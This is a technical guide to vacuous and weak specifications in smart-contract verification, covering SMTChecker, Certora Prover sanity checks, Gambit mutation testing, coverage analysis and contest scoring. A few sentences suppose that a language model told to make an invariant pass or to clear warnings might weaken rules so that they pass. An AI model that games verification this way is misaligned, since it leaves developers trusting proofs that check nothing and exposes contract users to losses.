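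SMTChecker has one built-in check for this problem, the `constantCondition` target, which covers trivial conditions and unreachable code. The second `require` in `checkFee` is the kind of condition it should detect, because it can never hold once the first has. The check is on by default when both engines run, but the sample settings in the Ethereum Foundation's guide use CHC and the `assert` target alone, so anyone who copies them turns it off.

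Probably only BMC runs this check. The documentation's list of targets doesn't divide them by engine, but the developers write that all of them run by default "if all engines are enabled". Alt and colleagues, whose paper concentrates on CHC, leave trivial conditions out of their list of targets. That is weak evidence, because their list includes insufficient funds for a transfer, a target that Solidity (2024) didn't announce for CHC until version 0.8.26. The form of the CHC rules is better evidence, because they produce a warning when the solver can reach an error, whereas a check for unreachable code has to produce one when the solver can't reach something. Users can check this in their own version of the compiler, since every warning about a property includes the name of the engine that produced it.

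If BMC does check for unreachable code, it would still miss the code after `require(closed)` in `checkCap`, because it allows `closed` to be either true or false. CHC can establish that the flag never changes, but it would not be the engine looking for unreachable code.

The vacuity test described earlier covers both examples, and users can run it by hand. They temporarily replace the assertion with `assert(false)` and check that SMTChecker gives a warning. If it doesn't, either no execution gets past the assumptions or the check never ran, and either problem needs fixing.

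The false claim about the robot, that it can never reach (2, 4), uses the same idea with a more specific target:

```solidity
function reach_2_4() public view {
    assert(!(x == 2 && y == 4));
}
```

SMTChecker's trace lists each move, left and up once and then right and up three times, with the robot's position after it.

The trace is worth reading because it may reach the assertion only in a trivial case. Suppose the developer adds a function that sets `closed` to true. `assert(false)` now fails, but perhaps only with a trace in which somebody closes the sale before anyone has bought anything. Asserting `sold == 0` instead makes the solver look for a closed sale with at least one item sold. A trace can also be spurious if it depends on behaviour that SMTChecker added because it couldn't model the code exactly, so the user should check that the real contract could take each step.

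Until 2023, the compiler printed nothing about the targets it had proved. It now prints one message per engine with the number of proved targets, and `--model-checker-show-proved` lists them. An assertion missing from the list was either unproved or never checked. But the assertions in `checkFee` and `checkCap` would both appear there, because SMTChecker proved them.

The table gives the expected results for the examples above, with both engines on unless the example turns them off. "Exposed" means that the output gives a user a reason to investigate.

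| Example | `constantCondition` | List of proved targets | `assert(false)` in place of the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| `checkFee`, contradictory assumptions | exposed | missed | exposed |
| `checkCap`, flag that is never true | missed | missed | exposed |
| `checkCap`, assumption that repeats the assertion | missed | missed | missed |
| `Pricing`, skipped as abstract | missed | exposed | exposed |
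| any contract with the engine set to "none" | missed | exposed | exposed |
| `checkCode`, undecided | missed | exposed | missed |

Testing with `assert(false)` does not expose the problem in `checkCode`, because the solver no longer has to factor anything. It only has to find two numbers greater than 1, which is easy and provides no evidence about the original assertion.

CHC can also print the facts about the contract's state that it found for a proof, through the option `--model-checker-invariants`, which is off by default. The proof for `checkCap` depends on `closed` always being false. If that fact appears in the output, an author who expected sales to close will see the problem.

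### The proposal to remove BMC

In February 2025, the Solidity team proposed to deprecate BMC and eventually remove it. In *On deprecating model checker's BMC engine*, they argued that CHC is more powerful and precise, and that BMC was no longer worth the effort of maintaining. They asked users what they used BMC for and planned to go ahead unless serious objections arose. BMC also has uses outside the compiler. For example, *CC-SolBMC* describes a tool that builds on BMC to measure condition coverage, or whether tests make each condition both true and false.

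The plan hasn't appeared in the compiler's main deprecation announcements. Version 0.8.31, from December 2025, introduced the first warnings about features that version 0.9.0 will remove, but none of those warnings covered BMC. The further warnings announced with version 0.8.35 in April 2026 concern only names that will become reserved words, and the changelog in Solidity's *Version 0.8.35* doesn't mention SMTChecker. So BMC appears to be staying for now, though nothing in these releases withdraws the proposal.

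If the team removes BMC and only BMC supports `constantCondition`, SMTChecker will lose its only automatic check for unreachable code unless the developers rebuild that check in CHC. They have extended CHC before, as with the target for insufficient funds. A CHC version would take more work because the solver would have to show that no sequence of calls reaches a line, but it could also catch the flag in `Sale`. The manual `assert(false)` method doesn't depend on BMC, since CHC handles ordinary assertions.

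## Certora Prover: how rules become vacuous and what the sanity checks find

Certora Prover marks a vacuous rule as verified unless the user turns on its sanity checks, which are off by default. A rule usually becomes vacuous because one of its assumptions contradicts something in the contract, in Solidity's own checks or in the tool's settings, so nobody sees both halves of the contradiction together. Rules rarely contain two assumptions that plainly contradict each other.

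### Calls that cannot complete

The rule below is for the vault, which still lacks the line that reduces the customer's balance:

```
rule depositThenWithdraw() {
    env e;
    uint256 start = balance(e.msg.sender);
    deposit(e);
    withdraw(e, e.msg.value);
    assert balance(e.msg.sender) == start;
}
```

The rule checks that depositing ether and then withdrawing it leaves the balance unchanged. In the faulty vault, a customer who does this with 100 ends up with 100 too much, yet the rule passes. Both calls use the same `e`, so they carry the same amount of ether. `withdraw` isn't `payable`, so it reverts if it receives any. The Prover drops executions that revert, so the rule is checked only for deposits of zero.

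The rule isn't vacuous, because this vault accepts a deposit of zero. In a similar example in Certora's manual, `deposit` rejects zero. One call then needs ether and the other refuses it, so no execution gets past both. The stricter contract is actually easier to diagnose, since a vacuity check catches an empty rule but not one that covers only deposits of nothing. The repair is the same for both contracts, a second environment with the same sender:

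```
env e2;
require e2.msg.sender == e.msg.sender;
withdraw(e2, e.msg.value);
```

Even a function that only reads data can make a rule vacuous. Certora describes a rule about tokens that starts with `require balanceOf(0, token) == 0`, which is meant to exclude states where the zero address holds tokens. The contract's `balanceOf` reverts for that address, so the assumption never finishes evaluating and the rule excludes every execution.

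The contradiction can also come from a call to a missing function. According to Certora's *Prover Release Notes*, since September 2024 a rule can call a function on any variable that holds an address, and the Prover considers every contract in the run that defines the function. If no contract does, the Prover inserts `require(false)`. A user who forgets to include the token contract may therefore get a vacuous pass from a correctly written rule. Certora's *Common Pitfalls*, an older manual chapter, describes another case where a rule passes the same variable of raw input data to two different functions. The first four bytes of that data identify the function, so no value works for both calls. Certora said it would soon fix this problem.

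The assumption $a > t$ made property 1 vacuous, but it works well with `@withrevert`, which keeps the executions that revert:

```
require a > total();
withdraw@withrevert(e, a);
assert lastReverted;
```

`lastReverted` describes only the most recent contract call, so in `assert bar() => lastReverted` it refers to `bar`, not to an earlier call. Until July 2024, a rule could also read it after a call without `@withrevert`, where it is useless because the Prover has already dropped the reverting executions. Certora found that this led to incorrect specifications, and the Prover now rejects such rules.

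Reverts confuse even experienced people. In the forum thread *Vacuous rule in the documentation*, a user questioned a rule from Certora's own documentation. The rule inserts a key into a list and then asserts that, if the key is absent and other conditions hold, the insertion succeeded. The user thought the assertion's condition could never be true. The person who replied agreed that the rule was wrong, because it should look for the key before the insertion, but said it wasn't vacuous. They were right that it wasn't vacuous, but moving the check wouldn't change the verdict. If the insertion succeeds, the assertion is true either way. If it reverts, the list returns to its old state, so checking afterwards gives the same answer as checking before.

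### Assumptions that leave too little

RareSkills' *Certora Require, Assert, and Satisfy* includes a rule for a simple counter. The rule calls `increment` three times and asserts that the count started at 0 and rose by 3. It fails because the Prover may start from any state, and here it starts with a count of 10. The tutorial adds `require count() == 0`, and the rule then passes.

The first assertion now repeats the assumption, and the second checks only one starting value, so a counter that gets stuck at 3 would also pass. Deleting the first assertion would have been better, because a correct counter rises by 3 from any starting value at which the calls complete.

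At least that `require` is in the rule. Authors can place assumptions in several other parts of a specification, where a reader of the rule won't see them. One such place is a summary, which tells the Prover to use a simple description instead of a function's code. Authors use summaries for functions that take too long to analyze. Suppose the shop with the faulty fee had a function `buy` that charges the price plus the fee, and the author wrote:

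```
function fee(uint256) internal returns (uint256) => ALWAYS(0);
```

The Prover would then assume a zero fee in every rule about `buy`, so none of them could detect that the shop charges twice the price. A summary that allows any result is safer because it includes whatever the real function returns, though it may cause false alarms.

Ghost variables are another place. These exist only in the specification, and hooks update them when the contract reads or writes its storage. The invariant that the vault's total equals the sum of its balances needs one, because CVL authors traditionally build such a sum step by step. Adapted from a token example by RareSkills, it looks like this:

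```
ghost mathint owed {
    init_state axiom owed == 0;
}

hook Sload uint256 b balance[KEY address u] {
    require owed >= to_mathint(b);
}

hook Sstore balance[KEY address u] uint256 newB (uint256 oldB) {
    owed = owed - oldB + newB;
}

invariant solvent()
    to_mathint(total()) == owed;
```

The axiom sets the sum to zero at deployment. The first hook assumes that no single balance exceeds the sum, which is true of any sum of non-negative numbers. Deleting the word `init_state` makes the axiom apply in every state. The first hook then forces every balance that the contract reads to be zero, so the only withdrawal left to check is `withdraw(0)`. Property 4, which requires the customer's balance to fall by the amount withdrawn, should then pass on the faulty vault.

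An invariant also carries an assumption of its own. The Prover first checks that it holds after the constructor, which is the base case. For each function, it then assumes the invariant, calls the function and checks the invariant again. This is ordinary induction and perfectly sound, but authors can attach further assumptions to a function in a `preserved` block:

```
invariant solvent()
    to_mathint(total()) == owed
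    {
        preserved withdraw(uint256 a) { require a == 0; }
    }
```

The faulty vault satisfies this version of the invariant too, because withdrawing zero can't make the total wrong. Few people would write that line deliberately, but a model instructed to make the invariant pass might.

A rule can assume an invariant with `requireInvariant`. This is sound if someone has proved the invariant, but the proof need not be part of the same run. The Prover checks strong invariants before an unknown external call and assumes them again afterwards. In April, Certora (2026) announced that a rule that uses `requireInvariant` with a strong invariant now also assumes it again after every point where the Prover gives storage arbitrary values. This removes false alarms if the invariant is true, but may hide real violations if it is false.

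### Settings that discard executions

A solver can't handle a loop of unknown length, so the Prover replaces the loop with a fixed number of copies of its body. The default is one copy, according to Certora's *Loop Unrolling*. If an execution needs more copies, the Prover normally reports a violation, but with `--optimistic_loop` it ignores that execution.

Certora's example is a function that counts up to `n` and returns the result. With two copies of the loop body, optimistic mode proves the false claim that the result is always below 5, because a counterexample would need at least five iterations. Certora calls the mode unsound but useful, with some justification, since it also proves the true claim that the function returns `n`, which the default mode rejects when `n` exceeds 2.

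Too few copies of a loop can also make a rule vacuous. Certora's *Understanding gaps between high and low level code* describes a loop that can end only after several rounds. With a limit of two, no execution reaches the end of the loop, so in optimistic mode any rule that calls the function has no executions left to check. The right limit may also depend on the compiler. In one Certora example, three copies are enough with Solidity 0.8.18, but 0.7.6 needs four. Bytecode from the older compiler first checks that another contract has code, and the Prover incorrectly treats this check as the loop's exit condition. Changing only the compiler version could therefore make a rule vacuous.

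Solidity does not revert when a number is too big for the type it is explicitly converted to. Converting 300 to an 8-bit unsigned integer, for example, gives 44. In February, Certora (2026) introduced an option that assumes such conversions never go out of range. Certora says that this leaves out real behaviour, so a contract that loses money through an out-of-range conversion can pass every rule with the option on.

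### Version 8.6.3 and zeroed storage

Until version 8.6.3, released on 6 January 2026 (Certora, 2026), the Prover made an over-narrow assumption in the base case of an invariant. It set the storage of every contract in the run to zero, as if they had all just been deployed together (Runquist, *Prover Version 8.6.3*). Now only the contract under verification starts with zeroed storage, and the others may be in any state.

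Suppose a vault's constructor copies a withdrawal limit from a registry contract, and no function changes the limit later. The invariant to prove is that the limit never exceeds 1,000. Under the old behaviour, the registry was empty, so the constructor copied zero and the invariant passed. On the blockchain, the registry might already contain 5,000, and the invariant would then be false as soon as the vault was deployed.

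No vacuity check could have helped, because the constructor did complete. The assumption allowed one state of the registry but excluded the one that mattered. Version 8.6.3 of the Prover can produce a counterexample with 5,000 in the registry.

Runquist warns that specifications which passed before may now fail for this reason. If the registry does enforce a limit of 1,000, the author can state this in a `preserved constructor` block, which Certora (2025) had introduced in November. A setting also restores the old behaviour, but the block is preferable because a reviewer can read what it assumes about the registry and check that against the real one. The setting applies to every other contract in the run without naming any of them.

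### What each sanity check does

The option `--rule_sanity basic` checks for vacuity and trivial invariants, and `--rule_sanity advanced` adds three more checks. Certora's *CLI Options* recommends using the option routinely, and also whenever a rule passes surprisingly quickly.

In the notation used so far, $C$ describes the executions that the code allows, $A$ the assumptions and $P$ the assertion. Each check looks for a solution to a query and gives a warning if there is none:

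| Check | Query | A warning means | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuity | $C \wedge A$ | no execution reaches the end of the rule | basic |
| Trivial invariant | $\neg I$, in any state | the invariant $I$ holds even in unreachable states | basic |
| Assert tautology | $\neg P$, with function bodies | the assertion holds without any assumptions | advanced |
| Assertion structure, for $p \Rightarrow q$ | $C \wedge A$ with $p$, with $\neg p$ and with $\neg q$ | a simpler assertion would do | advanced |
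| Redundant require | $A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_{k-1} \wedge \neg A_k$ | assumption $k$ excludes nothing new | advanced |

The vacuity check automates the `assert false` test that SMTChecker users run by hand. It removes the author's assertions and adds `assert false` at the end of the rule. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks (Solana)* describes a version for the Solana blockchain that adds `satisfy(true)` instead, which has the same effect.

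The vacuity check passes if at least one execution reaches the end of the rule. If an assertion is inside an `if` and every execution that enters the branch reverts, the check still passes as long as another execution reaches the end. According to Certora's user guide, passing the check means that some input reaches all the assertions, but this is correct only for rules without branches.

The trivial invariant check catches invariants such as "the square of a number is never negative", which are true regardless of the contract's history. Certora suggests rewriting them as rules, which take less work to prove.

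Certora's manual and user guide describe the tautology check differently. According to the manual, the check removes `require` and `if` conditions and takes the bodies of contract functions into account. According to the user guide, it removes "preconditions and operations" and evaluates only the assertion. The manual must be right about the function bodies, because the user guide's own example depends on them. In that example, a rule transfers tokens, stores the receiver's new balance in a variable, and then asserts that the receiver's balance is no greater than the variable. The assertion is always true because it compares a number with itself. But if the check discarded the call that filled the variable, the variable could hold 3 while the balance was 5, so the assertion could fail and the check would not flag the rule.

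Neither document settles whether the transfer itself stays in the query. In this example it makes no difference, but for the vault it will.

The assertion structure check applies to compound assertions. In a RareSkills example, the Prover verifies `assert x < 0 => 1 == 2` for an unsigned `x`, even though the conclusion is false, because the condition never holds. The tautology check would also find this, but it would miss cases where the condition is false only because of an assumption. For example, a rule might require `amount > 0` and then assert something about the case `amount == 0`. The assertion isn't a tautology, since it could fail without the assumption, but the structure check warns that its condition is always false under the rule. The check also covers "or" and "if and only if". For instance, it warns when one side of an "or" is always true.

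The redundant require check compares each assumption with the ones before it. If a rule requires `x > 3` and then `x > 2`, the check flags the second. If the order is reversed, it should flag neither, since each assumption excludes something new. The check can flag only harmless assumptions, because an assumption that hides a bug excludes executions that nothing else excludes and so is never redundant.

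### The vault's four properties

As a CVL rule, property 3 looks like this:

```
rule totalFalls(uint256 a) {
    env e;
    mathint start = total();
    withdraw(e, a);
    assert total() == start - a;
}
```

The other three properties need only small changes. On the faulty vault, these results follow from Certora's definitions:

| Property | Verdict | Basic mode | Advanced mode |
|---|---|---|---|
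| 1: if $a > t$, the balance falls by $a$ | verified | vacuity warning | vacuity warning |
| 2: the balance is never negative | verified | no warning | tautology warning |
| 3: the total falls by $a$ | verified | no warning | depends on the query |
| 4: the balance falls by $a$ | violated | no warning | no warning |

Basic mode flags property 1, whose assumption makes every withdrawal revert, but not property 2, whose assertion can never fail. If property 2 were written as an invariant instead of a rule, basic mode would flag it too, because that mode runs the trivial invariant check but not the tautology check.

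Property 3 passes basic mode because an ordinary withdrawal reaches its last line. A team whose specification consisted of properties 2 and 3 would see two verified rules and no warnings, even though any customer with a balance can empty the vault.

In advanced mode, the tautology check does not distinguish property 3, which is weak, from property 4, which the vault most needs. If the check keeps the call to `withdraw`, as the manual's wording suggests, the query is $C \wedge \neg P$, which has no solution for any property that passes without assumptions. Property 3 would then get a warning, and so would property 4 after the programmer repairs the vault. If the check removes the call, neither property gets a warning.

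### A reachable end and a missing danger

Let $D$ describe the executions in which something could go wrong. The rule can find the bug only if $C \wedge A \wedge D$ has a solution, but the vacuity check only looks for a solution to $C \wedge A$, which can have many even when $C \wedge A \wedge D$ has none. In `depositThenWithdraw`, there is an execution that reaches the end for every vault state and every customer, but none of these executions deposits any money.

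An author who suspects this can describe the danger to the Prover. CVL has a statement for the purpose, `satisfy`, which passes if at least one execution makes its condition true. Replacing the last line of the rule with

```
satisfy e.msg.value > 0;
```

gives a failure and reveals that the rule covers no real deposits. `satisfy a > 0` would do the same for the vault with the altered ghost axiom, and `satisfy to == e.msg.sender` for a token rule that excludes self-transfers. When the statement passes, the Prover shows the execution that it found.

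With `satisfy`, the rule's author still has to think of the danger, and an author who has thought of self-transfers probably won't exclude them by accident. It is more useful to a reviewer, who can go through a list of situations the contract must handle and check that each rule allows them.

The witness may also start from an impossible state. When RareSkills used `satisfy` to look for a count of 8 after three increments, the Prover started the count at 5. The same can happen in the vacuity check. In the sale contract with the flag `closed`, which no function sets, a CVL rule that requires the flag to be true would pass the check, because the Prover may begin with the flag already set. This helps with that contract, as it did with BMC, because the rule about the cap then fails. If the code did respect the cap, however, the rule would pass, but the Prover would have checked it only on states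 that the contract can't reach.

If a rule has several `satisfy` statements, the Prover by default assumes the earlier ones when it checks the later ones. For example, `satisfy b` followed by `satisfy !b` fails at the second statement, although each can be satisfied alone. The option `--independent_satisfy` makes the Prover check each statement independently. With `--multi_assert_check`, the Prover reports a result for each assertion and similarly assumes the earlier ones. The rule passes only if every assertion passes, but an assertion that passes after a failed one may do so vacuously.

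The Prover can also look for functions that never complete. Certora's *Built-in Rules* describes a rule called `sanity`, which is unrelated to the `--rule_sanity` option. It calls each contract function with arbitrary inputs and requires at least one call to finish without reverting. If a function fails, every rule that makes a normal call to it is vacuous. Certora says the most likely cause is loop unrolling, and recommends running `sanity` at the start of a project.

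`sanity` only requires that one call to a function can finish without reverting. A function that loops over a list can return immediately when the list is empty, so it can pass `sanity` even if the code in the loop always reverts. `deepSanity` checks more of the function. It picks points in the code, ten by default, such as the branches of a large `if`, and looks for an execution that reaches each one. To do this, it adds a marker variable at each point and tries to prove that the marker never becomes true. It chooses the points with a heuristic, and Certora advises users to write their own checks for loops that run only under certain conditions.

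### Faults in the checks

Certora's release notes record several errors in the sanity checks themselves. Until version 7.3.0, in April 2024, the report could show a rule as verified when its sanity check had timed out, before the solver had determined whether the rule was vacuous. An older edition of the *Prover Release Notes* lists a related fix from September 2023, when the tool began to report sanity check timeouts.

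That month's releases also fixed an error in which the Prover dropped quantifiers, the "for all" and "there exists" parts of a formula, while preparing the vacuity check. If a rule's contradiction was in one of those parts, the check could have found an execution that the rule didn't allow. In January 2024, Certora fixed a tautology check that had missed some tautologies, though the notes don't describe them.

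These old errors need not concern users of a current version. But a report published in 2023 may mark vacuous rules as verified even if the team did everything right, so anyone who relies on one should run the specification again. Anyone using older scripts that read the built-in `sanity` rule should check them too, because Certora reversed the meaning of its results in January 2024. Before then, the rule tried to prove that no call could finish, so "violated" was the good result.

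Some changes to the Prover's report have made vacuity easier to notice. Since November 2023, the report has shown an alert when all paths through an ordinary call revert. Since January 2025, it has also provided call traces for sanity checks, although the manual's page on these checks still contains the statement that they have none.

### Warnings about sound rules

Certora recommends starting with basic mode because advanced mode also flags rules that are correct. A redundant assumption is usually just a reminder to the reader. Rules that apply to every function of a contract cause more trouble. One example in Certora's documentation concerns allowances, which let one account spend another's tokens. The rule calls an arbitrary function and asserts that if an allowance has gone up, the owner made the call:

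```
assert allowance_after > allowance_before => e.msg.sender == owner;
```

For `transfer`, which never raises an allowance, the condition is always false, and the structure check should give a warning. The rule should still cover `transfer`, because a faulty version might raise allowances. A contract with 30 functions could produce more than 20 such warnings for one good rule, and people will stop reading that many. A model told to remove all warnings might weaken the rule by restricting it to the functions that do raise allowances.

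A real mistake can meanwhile pass most of the checks. This rule, adapted from Certora's *Coverage Info*, seems to be about who can become the manager of a fund:

```
rule noStrangerTakesOver(uint256 fund, method f) {
    env e;
    calldataarg args;
    address stranger;
    address oldManager = getCurrentManager(fund);
    require stranger != oldManager && stranger != e.msg.sender;
    f(e, args);
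    address newManager = getCurrentManager(fund);
    assert newManager != stranger || newManager != oldManager;
}
```

The new manager can't equal two different addresses, so the assertion holds whatever `f` does. The author probably meant to assert only the first half. The vacuity check finds many executions, so it gives no warning. The tautology check gives none either, because it removes the `require`, and the assertion can then fail when all three addresses are the same. This also means the `require` isn't redundant.

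The remaining check, the structure check, warns if one half of the "or" is always true. If no function can put a stranger in charge, the first half is always true and the author gets a warning. If the contract has a function that lets anyone appoint a new manager, each half can be false for that function, so the check gives no warning for the function that contains the bug.

For such cases, Certora offers a separate analysis, `--coverage_info`, which marks the parts of the code and the specification that the proof needed. For this rule, it shows that the call to `f` was irrelevant. Its basic mode can mark needed parts as unneeded or unneeded parts as needed, and the tool can't always trace a step in the proof back to a line of Solidity. The analysis does address how much of the contract a proof depends on, which Certora says its vacuity check does not measure. For that purpose, the company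 refers users to mutation testing, which changes the contract and checks whether any rule fails.

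## Measuring how strong a specification is

Mutation testing measures how strong a specification is by creating copies of the contract with small errors, called mutants, and counting how many make a property fail. If someone deletes a line and every property still passes, the specification would not detect the same omission by a programmer.

### From mutants to a score

An open-source tool called Gambit produces the mutants. It searches the Solidity source for places where one of a fixed set of changes, called mutation operators, can apply, and writes a separate copy of the file for each change. By default it also checks that the copies compile. Certora's *Gambit*, the tool's manual page, lists ten operators:

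| Operator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| binary operator | `a + b` | `a - b` |
| unary operator | `~a` | `-a` |
| `require` condition | `require(some_condition())` | `require(true)` |
| assignment | `x = foo();` | `x = -1;` |
| deletion | `foo();` | `assert(true);` |
| `if` condition | `if (C) {...}` | `if (true) {...}` |
| swapped operands | `a - b` | `b - a` |
| delegate call | `_c.delegatecall(...)` | `_c.call(...)` |
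| function argument (disabled) | `add(a, b)` | `add(a, a)` |
| swapped arguments (disabled) | `add(a, b)` | `add(b, a)` |

According to Certora's *Using Gambit with the Prover*, a second tool, `certoraMutate`, runs the Prover on the original contract to see which rules pass, then on every mutant with the same specification and settings. A rule catches a mutant if it passes on the original and fails on the mutant. Users can also add mutants they wrote by hand.

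With $N$ mutants, of which $E$ behave exactly like the original and $K$ make at least one property fail, the mutation score is

$$\frac{K}{N - E}$$

Suppose we make three mutants of the faulty vault. One replaces the `require` in `withdraw` with `require(true)`, and the other two each delete one of the function's two remaining statements. A specification with only `totalFalls` catches one of the three. Adding the two properties from the earlier coverage example, about `paid` and about withdrawals above the balance, lets it catch all three, although customers can still empty the original vault.

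The same three properties do worse on the repaired vault. `withdraw` now includes `balance[msg.sender] -= a`, and one mutant deletes that line, which recreates the faulty vault. All three properties pass on this mutant. Mutation testing therefore exposes the gap when the contract is correct but not when it has the bug, because no operator in the table adds a missing line.

### Mutants that change nothing

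In the repaired vault, replacing the first statement with `require(true)` has no effect. A customer who asks for more than her balance now makes the subtraction go below zero, and the call reverts anyway. This is an equivalent mutant, and no correct property can catch it. (In the faulty vault the same change lets anyone withdraw without a balance.)

The repaired vault has four mutants of this kind, one for each statement. The three properties catch two of them. Of the two survivors, one is equivalent to the original code and the other lets customers empty the vault. The mutation score excludes the equivalent mutant, so it is two out of three. The "Coverage" figure in the `certoraMutate` report would be 50 per cent, because it divides by all the mutants, and even a perfect specification would get only 75 per cent. A low figure may therefore reflect a weak specification or many equivalent mutants.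 The report lists both kinds of survivor as uncaught, so somebody has to read the changes to tell them apart.

No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, but some are easy to find. Runtime Verification's *Testing ERC-20 Tokens Part 2*, which applies Gambit to token tests, mentions trying to prove that the original and the mutant are equivalent, or comparing their compiled code. Comparing compiled code would probably miss the equivalent mutant of the vault's redundant `require`, since the compiled original contains an extra comparison.

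Vacuous rules can also distort the score. Property 1 is vacuous on the faulty vault because `total -= a` makes every call with $a > t$ revert. If a mutant deletes that line, such calls can complete, and the assertion about the customer's balance fails. Property 1 then catches a mutant even though it checked nothing on the original. According to the manual, `certoraMutate` ignores rules that failed the basic sanity checks on the original. But Certora announced in the release notes for version 7.3.0 that such rules would count if they catch a mutant. These descriptions conflict, so it is safer to fix vacuity warnings before measuring the score.

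The report also has a "Solo Rules" figure. The manual defines it as the share of rules that catch a mutant no other rule catches, while Certora's *Gambit*, the blog post that announced the tool, counts the mutants caught by only one rule. If one rule catches eight mutants that no other rule catches, and two other rules both catch the same two mutants, the figure is one in three by the manual's definition and eight in ten by the post's. The post treats a higher figure as better, which seems doubtful because adding a broad invariant that overlaps with existing rules would lower the figure without weakening the specification.

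### What it costs

Producing mutants takes almost no time. In one of Certora's examples, Gambit makes 34 from a single file in 0.69 seconds. Checking them all, however, would take 35 runs of the Prover, one for each mutant and one for the original, and each run has to check the whole specification. Certora warns that a mutation test may take several hours. If the test reaches a global time limit, the user gets only the results collected so far.

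Most users will therefore test a sample. The manual's example configuration uses five mutants, which is enough to find an obvious gap but too few for a reliable score. A specification that catches 80 per cent of a large set of mutants has about a one in three chance ($0.8^5$) of catching all five in a random sample. Gambit also draws the same sample each time unless the user changes the seed, so a team can reach five out of five by writing properties for those five mutants.

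Hand-written mutants can be more useful for the effort they take. In *Certora FV Practical Guide*, Zoid (2024) recommends writing one for each rule as soon as the rule is finished. The rule should pass on the real contract and fail on the altered one. This takes one extra run and catches most rules that check nothing, but it tests the rule only against the error that the mutant's author had in mind.

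### Contests that pay for caught mutants

Verification contests use the same idea to grade people's rules. Code4rena's *Blockswap Formal Verification Contest with Certora* (2023) offered $30,000 for specifications of a staking system on Ethereum. Of that, 55 per cent was for rules that found real bugs, 35 per cent for rules that caught bugs the organisers had injected, and 10 per cent for participation. To qualify for the participation share, a specification had to pass on the original code and fail on a public set of injected bugs. Rules that no execution could reach did not count.

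A bug was worth less if more people caught it. For a bug with initial value $X$ and $n$ finders, each finder received

$$\frac{X \cdot 0.9^{\,n-1}}{n}$$

A sole finder got the full value, while each of five finders got about 13 per cent of it. Unlike a plain mutation score, this scoring rewards unusual properties.

The organisers revealed the remaining injected bugs only after the deadline, so nobody could write rules to fit them. Gambit's seed matters for the same reason.

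In later contests the balance moved towards mutants. Zoid, in *Practical Guide to Certora Formal Verification Contests*, gives the newer split as 70 per cent for hidden mutants, 20 per cent for real bugs and 10 per cent for participation. He works through a mutant from a contest on Uniswap v4, a trading system. The original function transfers a token to the address `to`, and the mutant sends it to the contract itself. His rule catches this with one assertion after the call:

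```
assert(ownerOf(e, id) == to);
```

In another contest, on the lending system Euler, a single high-level invariant caught all three public mutants.

Published scores for whole specifications are scarce, but Certora (2025) reported how many individual rules caught at least one mutant in two contests on Rust contracts for the Stellar blockchain. In the first, 21 participants wrote 996 rules, of which 229 (23 per cent) caught a mutant. In the second, 26 participants wrote 1,627 rules, of which 456 (28 per cent) did. Roughly three quarters of the rules caught none, even though all the participants had a financial reason to catch mutants. Some of those rules may still be useful, because the organisers wrote a limited set of mutants and a rule about unaltered code could not catch any. But the figures suggest that the number of verified rules is a poor guide to what a specification covers.

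### Which lines a proof used

Mutation testing takes a lot of computation because it needs a new proof for every change. *Proof-based coverage metrics for formal verification* proposes examining the original proof instead to find which parts of the system it needed. With an SMT solver, this information comes from an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the formula's conditions that cannot all be true together.

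Tomb and Joshi obtain the core for Dafny programs by giving each statement a label that works like a switch. When a switch is on, the solver must take that statement into account. All the switches start on, and when the solver reports that no counterexample exists, it also lists the switches its proof relied on.

The extra work is modest compared with mutation. Across four codebases, total proof time rose by 20 to 73 per cent, mostly because of a few difficult queries. The median query took between 4 per cent less time and 6 per cent more. Some proofs stopped working, and on the largest project failures rose from 3 to 15 among about 11,000 goals.

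The Prover's `--coverage_info` option provides the same kind of analysis for the solver's version of a rule. The results appear in the Prover's report under the heading "Unsat Core page". Certora colours a line green if the proof needed every value on it, yellow if it needed some and red if it needed none. The tool has no information about uncoloured lines, so they may or may not matter.

A green line can still be poorly specified. Suppose the author of the vault replaces the assertion in `totalFalls` with a weaker one:

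```
assert total() <= start;
```

The proof needs `total -= a`, because if the solver ignored that line, it could give the total any value, including a higher one. The line should therefore be green. But a mutant that deletes the line leaves the total unchanged, and the assertion still holds. The core therefore shows only that some change to the line would violate the assertion, which can still miss a likely mistake such as deleting the line.

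Red lines are more informative. If a precise analysis shows that no value on a line matters to any proof, every mutant that changes only those values will survive, so there is no need to run them. A solver's core may also include conditions that the proof didn't need. *SMT Solver Outputs*, the manual of the widely used solver cvc5, warns that a core is not guaranteed to be minimal. An unneeded condition can hide a gap by making a line green when it should be red.

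### A rounding error with a perfect score

Both methods compare the specification with the existing code, so a property that repeats the code scores well on both. Rounding is a good example because it looks unimportant. Solidity has only whole numbers, so every division must round up or down, and Certora (2025) puts the cost of rounding mistakes in financial contracts at more than $100 million.

This vault gives its customers shares instead of balances. To withdraw money, a customer gives up a proportional number of shares, which the vault destroys, or "burns":

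```solidity
contract ShareVault {
    mapping(address => uint) public shares;
    uint public supply;
    uint public totalAssets;

    // (deposits go here)

    function withdraw(uint assets) public {
        uint burned = assets * supply / totalAssets;
        shares[msg.sender] -= burned;
        supply -= burned;
        totalAssets -= assets;
        // (the line that sends the money goes here)
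    }
}
```

Suppose the vault has 3 units of money and 2 shares, and somebody withdraws 1 unit. The vault should burn $1 \times 2 / 3$, or two thirds of a share. Solidity rounds this down to 0, so the vault pays out 1 unit without burning any shares, and the caller doesn't need to own any.

With larger numbers the loss is serious. A withdrawal is free whenever the assets withdrawn times the share supply is less than the vault's total assets. If a vault holds 1,000,000 units and has 1,000 shares, anyone can withdraw 999 units for free, then keep making free withdrawals of gradually smaller amounts until only 1,000 units are left.

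Now suppose that a language model, or a hurried engineer, reads the code and writes this rule:

```
rule burnsProportionalShares(uint256 assets) {
    env e;
    mathint expected = assets * supply() / totalAssets();
    mathint start = shares(e.msg.sender);
    withdraw(e, assets);
    assert shares(e.msg.sender) == start - expected;
}
```

This is a restating property. It passes on the faulty vault because CVL's division also rounds down. Ordinary withdrawals reach the assertion, so the property isn't vacuous. It would fail if the contract used a different formula, so it isn't tautological either.

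A rule that restates the contract's formula also gets a perfect mutation score on the line that contains the error. Let $f$ be the formula in the contract and $g$ the formula in a mutant. The rule catches the mutant if $g(x) \neq f(x)$ for some input $x$ on which the call completes, because that input is a counterexample. Otherwise, the mutant is equivalent and doesn't count. (A mutant that changes only which calls revert would escape, but a second restating property about reverts would catch it.) The proof also depends on that line, so a coverage analysis should colour it green.

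The correct formula rounds up:

```solidity
uint burned = (assets * supply + totalAssets - 1) / totalAssets;
```

In the example, the repaired vault burns 1 share, but the rule requires 0, so the rule rejects it. If somebody added the repair to the list of mutants, this rejection would count in the specification's favor.

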